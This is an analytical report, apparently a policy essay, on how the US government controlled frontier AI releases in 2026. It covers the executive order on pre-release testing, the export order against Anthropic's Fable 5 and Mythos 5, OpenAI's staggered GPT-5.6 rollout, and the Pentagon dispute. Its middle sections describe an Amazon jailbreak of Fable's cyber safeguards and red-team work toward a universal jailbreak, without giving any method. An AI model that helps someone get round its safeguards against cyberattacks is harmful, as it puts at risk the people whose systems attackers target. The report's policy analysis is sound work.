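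Cursor had already begun building competing products while it had access to OpenAI's models. Its maker, Anysphere, acknowledged in the spring that its latest product was based on a Chinese open-source model, according to The New Indian Express. The company then changed owners in August. That change is relevant if OpenAI is concerned that xAI could see its models' answers. It would be a weaker reason if OpenAI kept serving other customers whose owners train competing models and could see the same kind of data.

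Anthropic has made similar decisions. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another programming tool, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Two months later it withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, but said it would still allow benchmarking and safety tests. That exception matters because a developer that could block all testing by competitors could prevent them from checking its claims.

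### Competition law

US competition law generally lets a company choose its customers. A refusal to supply becomes unlawful mainly when a company uses it to gain or keep a monopoly. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski areas and had ended a joint ticket with its only local competitor. In *Trinko* (2004), the court said that case was at or near the limit of liability.

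Cursor could argue that OpenAI, like the ski company, was ending a profitable relationship to weaken a competitor. But it would have to prove that OpenAI had monopoly power or was likely to obtain it, which would be difficult while Anthropic, Google and the makers of open-weight models offer alternatives. EU law also requires a dominant position. If a court found one, a 2025 ruling about Google's Android Auto could help a company that had lost access. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company may have to give outside developers access to a platform it built for them, even if they could survive without it.

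Developers face greater legal risk when they act together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation in 2026, but, according to a Just Security article, uncertainty about competition law has limited the exchange. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a statement like their 2014 one on cybersecurity.

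There is a strong case for letting competitors share the IP addresses and payment details of fraudulent accounts, because one network of resellers may use several developers' models at once. But if the three companies agreed on which customers to refuse, they could shut a competitor out of all the leading closed American models. Guidance could let them share evidence of fraud but require each to decide independently whom to serve.

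## April to July 2026: the executive order on model testing and the export order against Anthropic

Until the summer of 2026, American developers decided when to release a model and which customers could use it. On 2 June President Trump invited them to let the government test their most capable models before release. Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using two new models. By the end of the month OpenAI was clearing customers with the government before letting them use its newest model.

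### Claude Mythos Preview

The change began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic claimed that the model could find thousands of critical software flaws. Because attackers could also use such a model, the company did not release it to the public and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in another dispute between the company and the government.

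The White House had previously distrusted such warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then its AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that after Sacks left that post in March, the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took over relations with Anthropic. They met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April, and both sides called the meeting productive. The same article reports that by early May officials were discussing an executive order that would let the government see new models before the public did.

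Some of these officials wanted the government to have first access to new models, but not the power to block their release. They feared the political consequences of a cyberattack carried out with AI, and they also wanted to know whether the models could help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies attack others. Early access was therefore useful to the government as a customer, as well as for protecting public safety.

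Independent tests supported part of Anthropic's claim. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged Mythos the most capable model for cybersecurity tasks, though it did not dramatically outperform the others in every evaluation. The security firm AISLE found that open-source models could detect many of the same flaws. If other models were close behind, the government needed a rule that covered them too, not just an arrangement with Anthropic.

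### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump held back a first draft of the order in May because he thought its 90-day review would stifle innovation. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Sacks, who no longer worked in the White House, reportedly helped persuade him to hold it back, and dropped his opposition when the review period was cut to 30 days.

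The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the final text. Section 3 takes a model through four steps:

1. Benchmark. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had until 1 August to devise a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
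2. Designation. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and White House advisers. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.
3. Government access. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The agencies must protect its confidential information and intellectual property.
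4. Trusted partners. The developer and the government together choose which organisations get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. If a developer hands over a model on 1 September, its partners can have it by 1 October, but the order doesn't limit how long their exclusive access can last. That access could give a security company an advantage over its competitors, because it could find and repair flaws that their tools still missed. Section 3 sets no criteria for choosing partners, but another part of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that officials should help to obtain such tools, which gives some idea of whom its drafters had in mind.

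The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than most agencies, which is a good reason to let it set the threshold. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has an interest in obtaining the most capable models early and keeping them from others.

Section 3 ends with a clause that disclaims any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The clause limits only that section, so officials can still use powers they find in other laws, such as export law. The order's final section also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not rely on the disclaimer to sue.

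The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system misses any developer that declines to take part, and that collecting sensitive details about models on federal computers could attract attackers. The Brennan Center doubted that the agencies had the staff for the work, since CISA had lost a third of its employees. It also asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out while officials and a developer still disagreed. The developer could legally release the model but would have to expect retaliation. If that prospect leads developers to wait for official approval that no law requires, the result is de facto licensing.

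### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, well before the testing framework was due. Fable was the public version of Mythos 5, a more restricted model, and had safeguards against its use for cyberattacks. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, according to Fortune (2026), which cites two people familiar with Amazon. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call he had scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day. The Decoder relays reports that executives from other technology companies also raised concerns, and that the White House acted after Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Trump approved the restriction, according to a Wall Street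 Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

Amazon develops models that compete with Claude, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Rivalry alone is therefore a poor explanation for Jassy's call.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, like the one that had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales a year earlier, and it required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California as well as customers abroad. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department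 Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

The export order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter's stated reason was a risk that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

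### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, an outsider who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and agreed that the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any ordinary defender would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

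The government had reason to worry about more than the flaws in the demonstration, because Fable was a version of Mythos 5 and a better jailbreak might have given the public something close to the restricted model. Anthropic said no tester had yet found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, but it expected someone eventually would. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a report that the head of the UK AISI's red team, which attacks models to test their safeguards, had said a few days earlier that the team had made "substantial progress" towards one.

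*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible reason. According to a single-source report, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. This would fit the letter's concern about foreign intelligence services better than the Amazon research does, but Anthropic said that officials had never raised the issue.

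Hoefer also distinguishes two ways to decide when a model is dangerous enough to control. Officials can restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, or they can restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. The first approach avoids pointless restrictions, while the second lets a government act before a capability has spread too widely to be withdrawn. On Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, neither approach justifies an order against Fable alone, because Fable had added nothing new and GPT-5.5 had the same capability. The order makes more sense if officials were worried about what a later jailbreak could unlock, but they published no such reasoning.

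### How Anthropic regained permission

On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable, so Mythos, the more powerful model, returned before the one with stronger safeguards. This sequence had some logic, because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the public.

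Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented". He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Alignment with US interests is a much looser standard than a low risk of diversion, since it could cover almost anything an official wanted from a model.

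In return, Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security problems, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the company had already committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. The first promise directly addresses the risk of misuse, while the second covers an area that the executive order had left to voluntary cooperation. The order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in testing, but the export letter gave it the leverage to obtain that second commitment.

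### Whether export law covers a model

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk, but raises three objections to how the department used these powers.

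The first concerns the meaning of "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, software or other technology. Drawings of a turbine blade qualify if a factory cannot make the blade without them. But the letter did not identify any controlled item for which Claude is necessary. The department might answer that a model can help develop hacking tools, some of which the export rules already cover, but it would then have to show that the model is necessary, and skilled people write such tools without it. The regulations mention "models" in their definition of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier. Even the Diffusion Rule controlled only a model's weights.

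The second objection is that using a model through an API may not be an export. A customer in Toronto who sends Claude a question gets back text, not the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions since, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, and this suggests that BIS did not already have that power. The government's best reply is that an answer can contain sensitive technical information, such as working code for an attack. But that is a stronger reason to control particular answers than to control all use of the model.

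The third objection is that the order was too broad. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter required a licence for every foreigner everywhere, so a Canadian engineer faced the same restriction as a Russian officer. Officials could argue that an intelligence service can open accounts through other countries, much as Chinese developers allegedly used resellers to distil American models. A worldwide rule would prevent this, but the service could still recruit an American or use an American's account.

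Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard.

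A court might have answered some of these questions in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion, a small San Jose company, makes software for drafting legal documents. Its developers in Canada lost access to Fable. Legion sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint argued the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

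Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No court had ruled on any of the objections, so the government could try the same method again. A future challenge would also be difficult because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual route for contesting agency action. Anthropic did not join Legion's lawsuit. While the order was in force, the company publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter, which was prudent because it needed Lutnick's permission to sell its best products.

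### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Three days after Legion sued, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a series of three models led by one called Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company showed the government the models and its plans for them before the launch. At the government's request, it then limited access to a small group of trusted partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of possible customers and received feedback on them. The first group included around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government cleared the models for general release in July.

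The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments could use the models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release*, it was unclear what criteria customers had to meet.

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and temporary, and said such a process should not become the long-term default. It had good reason to agree to a request, because the government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that the approach had no consistent rules or public transparency. Both descriptions fit the definition of de facto licensing, because no statute required OpenAI to submit its customers' names.

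### Comparing the two cases

The models were similar in cyber capability, as far as the published tests show. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as many output tokens. Roytburg and Nolan thought that Sol lagged slightly behind Mythos 5. In tests on the code of two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. These are mostly OpenAI's own results, and the government's classified benchmark was not yet ready. A small lead for Mythos 5 could justify somewhat stricter treatment, but would hardly justify a completely different procedure.

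Their safeguards are harder to rank, because Anthropic reported its testing in hours of human effort and OpenAI in hours of chip time. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. It also kept customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. OpenAI spent the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. For riskier requests, Sol's software could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. Both companies conceded that no safeguard is perfect.

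The clearest differences were in procedure:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Status when officials acted | Released three days earlier | Not yet released |
| Reported jailbreak | Yes, from Amazon | None made public |
| Form of the restriction | Licence requirement, with a threat of criminal charges | Request |
| Customers with access at first | None | Around 20 organisations |
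| First relaxation | Mythos 5 for selected US organisations, after 14 days | Plan to add customers the following week |
| End of the restriction | 30 June, after 18 days | July |

The reasons in the first two rows fit the purpose of the controls. If a model is already on sale, anyone who knows a jailbreak can use it at once, so officials have less time to negotiate. The government reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable before issuing an order. If so, it started with a request in both cases and compelled only the company that refused.

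But a request to withdraw a product is much more demanding than a request to delay one. Anthropic had to shut down Fable within hours, when customers had already begun to build on it, as Legion's case shows. OpenAI's customers were still waiting for a new product, and the company could plan its launch around the restriction and keep selling GPT-5.5. A delay of two or three weeks therefore hurt Anthropic more, even if OpenAI waited about as long. The two companies also did not differ in their cooperation before launch, since Anthropic too had let the government test its safeguards.

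The most serious doubt about equal treatment concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If it could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, as Anthropic claimed, the government needed a reason to leave it on sale. The reason could be that a model derived from Mythos 5 was especially dangerous. Otherwise, the government restricted only one of two companies whose models posed the risk it described. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time that the department could have ended speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat and on whether other models posed it.

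### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Much of that speculation came from a conflict that had begun before Mythos. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for AI's surveillance capabilities.

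On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats rest on opposite assumptions, that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and that they cannot do without it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed formal designations on 3 March under two laws. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the announcements, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

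The Pentagon had a serious argument that an army cannot safely depend on a supplier that might object during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, testified that its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. He also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to that use. Anthropic accepted that a government may choose suppliers whose terms suit it, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

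The harder question was whether the Pentagon could go further and label Anthropic a security risk. Two courts reached different answers, under different laws.

In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mainly for Anthropic. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Undisputed evidence showed that the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust Anthropic because the company had criticised it in the press. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing.

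The court also thought two things officials did after the designation were inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The following month, officials were discussing how to use Mythos.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the second designation, upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers any person who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. It found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had kept trying to do business with Anthropic throughout the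 company's years of public advocacy on AI safety and excluded it only after the company rejected the contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

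### Evidence about motive

The two rulings partly conflict on whether the Pentagon retaliated, and neither decided why Lutnick restricted Fable and Mythos in June. The Pentagon dispute is weak evidence of his reasons, because the Pentagon led that dispute and the Commerce Department led the June action. But if the report that Trump approved the June order is right, he was personally involved in both. Allies of the administration denied that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the June order.

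Several facts count against reading the June order as simple revenge. Relations had improved since April, and the immediate cause of the order was a warning from one of Anthropic's own investors. The government lifted the order within three weeks, and in that time it also asked Anthropic's main competitor to limit its new model. Officials' wish to use Mythos themselves is also easier to reconcile with the June order than with the Pentagon's label, because a government can consistently want a powerful tool for its own agencies and want to keep it from foreign ones.

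Other facts are harder to explain by security alone, especially the decision to leave GPT-5.5 on sale and the failure to give Anthropic specific written evidence. Haste could explain the lack of written evidence, since barely a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter. Officials may also have wanted to make an example of Anthropic for refusing a request, regardless of its politics. That would be a poor reason for an export control, but a different one from punishing a critic.

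In their letter, the House members asked for much of the evidence that could distinguish between these explanations: the technical evaluations behind the order, the date officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and the results of any tests of competing models. The charge of favouritism would be much weaker if the department had tested GPT-5.5 before 12 June and found it clearly less dangerous. If it had tested only Anthropic's models, it had no sound basis for treating Anthropic and OpenAI differently, whatever its officials thought of Anthropic.

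## August to November 2026: secret release reviews and the independence of the evaluators

When officials restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models in June, the government had no finished procedure for reviewing a model before release. Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to write one. They met the deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House decided not to publish the procedure. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

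### What the framework reportedly contains

The evidence for the main points varies in quality:

| Point | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test of cyber capabilities | Classified, along with the threshold | Executive order |
| Government access | Up to 30 days | Executive order |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Several unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings |
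| Open-weight models | Excluded | The same people |
| Reviewers | Various officials, with no single agency in charge | The same people |
| Trusted partners | No public list or criteria | None |

The unnamed people who spoke to Axios for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August added that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September quotes a source who summed up the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". A developer with the best model in the world can probably guess that the framework covers it, but one with the fourth-best model can't tell, and an official can decide either way.

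Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited" in their access. Axios does not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a developer could make little use of its best model for its own research during the review. The limits would also reduce the risk of accidents inside the company, a risk that earlier oversight proposals had mostly ignored.

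White House staff presented the framework to companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those attending. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies attended. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source developers. These accounts are compatible if a few small firms attended and most did not.

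OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. But according to Axios, officials did not let anyone at the August meeting scan or photograph the final text, so even those companies have to rely on memory. If an official later described the rules differently to two developers, neither could easily prove it.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. It had not done so by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, and there has been no sign of publication since.

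There is a strong security case for classifying the benchmark, because a published set of hacking tasks could show attackers what to attempt with a new model. But the order does not classify the framework itself, and officials could publish the review timetable, the criteria for partners or a way to challenge a decision without revealing anything about the benchmark. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios only that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes a critic who argues that the agencies involved have no executive privilege and that final decisions of this kind are public records.

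### The exemption for open-weight models

The exemption for open-weight models is poorly matched to the risk. Testing before release is most useful for these models because nobody can recall them afterwards. The exemption also lets a developer avoid review by publishing its model's weights.

Its defenders can point out that the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and that a voluntary American scheme would never have applied to them. Joseph Hoefer, the lobbyist who analysed the June export order, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. If officials had covered open-weight models anyway, they would have delayed only American ones. Restricting the use of Chinese models would require other measures, such as procurement rules or the Entity List.

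Opinions differ on who gains from the exemption. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed models than of Chinese competition. If so, the exemption is a measure against capture by the largest developers. But some open-weight developers told Nolan that the exemption could hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that the government had apparently approved.

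According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings, and Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive and an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. Huang's meeting is weak evidence that he obtained the exemption for open models, since others in Washington also favoured it. Mitchell reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, which suggests that officials had not settled the question.

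### The charge of de facto licensing

Adam Conner made the charge most fully in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that several steps together, rather than any single one, created a licensing system in which the government decides what standard a model must meet, who can have it early and when the public can. He treats the June export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview of GPT-5.6 "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the model "the green light".

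The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but conservatives and libertarians have made the same charge. In June, Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, described a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He added that not even the administration seemed to know the requirements. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called it "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Biden's order at least published its threshold and required only reports.

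An essay in Just Security, published days after Trump signed the order, suggests why such a system might suit both sides. It describes a "chokepoint state", which organises its agencies around controlling access to things others need, so that it can reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The largest developers may accept this because they expect to have more influence over a few officials than over Congress. The essay also warns that the public might never get a model, because there is no limit on the partners' exclusive access. GPT-5.6 is a counterexample so far, because it reached the public within two weeks.

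The administration responds that the framework is voluntary. The order disclaims any mandatory licence, and according to Nolan, the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. A company may also want a review because government testers can find dangers that its staff missed. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened the company.

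The events of June make the answer less convincing. Lawyers writing for Mondaq think participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a developer that released a leading closed model without review and suffered no consequences. Outsiders cannot look for such a case, because they learn who submitted a model only if the company or the government tells them.

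Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a power without published rules or court review. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also finds something to praise, because any workable system of mandatory review would need a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous.

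### What a delay is worth

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of capability. The median model to reach the top of this index has stayed there for about seven weeks. A 30-day hold on a release can therefore take up about 61 per cent of a typical lead, and it would eliminate any lead of 30 days or less.

How much a developer loses depends on whether its competitors face the same hold. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented companies from the licensing example, now develop models. Alder's model is ready on 1 September, seven weeks before Birch's better model, which will be ready on 20 October.

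| Whom officials hold for 30 days | Alder's release | Birch's release | Alder's time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 September | 20 October | 49 days |
| Both | 1 October | 19 November | 49 days |
| Alder only | 1 October | 20 October | 19 days |
| Birch only | 1 September | 19 November | 79 days |

If officials hold both models, each company loses a month of sales from its new product, but Alder's lead stays the same. If they hold only one, their choice of which model to hold can change Alder's lead by 60 days, which is longer than the typical lead. An official could greatly help one developer without ever rejecting another's model, by finishing one review in a day and the other in a month.

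The calculation probably overstates the loss for most companies. First place on an index is worth less if customers stay with a product they know, and some models lose first place to a newer model from the same company. A developer can reduce the delay by running its own final tests during the government's review, though the request for models close to launch leaves less time for this. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview on 26 June to general release on 9 July, a delay of 13 days, about a quarter of the typical lead.

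A delay can also be worthwhile. If a model can find flaws in the software of hospitals and banks, giving it to defenders a month before attackers get it may prevent losses much larger than the developer's. The order allows this in principle, but defenders outside the government can start work only after the 30-day review.

### Choosing trusted partners

The developer and the government choose the partners together. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who warned that this could let officials use the choice against companies in conflict with the administration.

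Two regional banks might be the same size, have equally good security teams and each write their own payment software. If one gets a new model six weeks before its public release, its staff can find and repair flaws in that software before criminals can use the model. The other bank has to do all its repairs after the release, when attackers can search for the flaws too. The first bank also learns earlier how to use the model in the rest of its business. A developer may want to give some partners early access to reward a large customer or win a new one.

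Conner gives a hypothetical example in which officials, under the present rules, could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported this happening. The example illustrates how little the published text rules out, since a party organisation could truthfully say that foreign hackers target it.

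There are good reasons to keep the group small. Each additional partner makes it more likely that someone will steal or misuse the model, and officials can check 20 organisations more thoroughly than 2,000. They could still publish the selection criteria, such as how important a company's systems are to the public and how good its security is, and publish the list of partners afterwards. A bank that was left out could then compare itself with the banks that were chosen.

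Foreign governments and companies have even less information about whether they can qualify. In August Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. The first partners Lutnick let back onto Mythos 5 in June were American organisations. A hospital in Munich may run much of the same commercial software as one in Chicago, and it will benefit when the software's maker repairs a flaw that an American partner found. But nobody will have used the new model to search the Munich hospital's own systems, and attackers can strike before anyone does.

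Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. This matters most for Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before release. If the framework's nondisclosure rules prevented such tests until the American review ended, British testers would have to start later or work faster, and the world would lose a second opinion independent of Washington. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, examines the order from an Indian perspective, as a question of access to frontier models and AI sovereignty. A country that expects to get access last has a reason to build its own models or adopt Chinese ones.

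### The Commerce Department's testing unit

Secrecy would matter less if outsiders could trust an independent evaluator. The obvious candidate was CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that had evaluated DeepSeek in 2025. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Lutnick renamed it CAISI at the start of Trump's second term. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

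The AI-testing unit lost its director in April, when the White House asked him to resign days after he started, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. He was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials believed the reason was the administration's feud with the company. The article gives no explanation from the White House. It can be reasonable to keep a recent employee of one developer from judging its competitors, but such a rule would have to apply equally to someone from OpenAI or Google, and it would normally come up before the appointment.

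In May the unit announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. It already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic from the Biden administration, so it could now expect to test models from five leading American developers. The same article reports that the White House told the unit to take the announcement down while officials finished the executive order.

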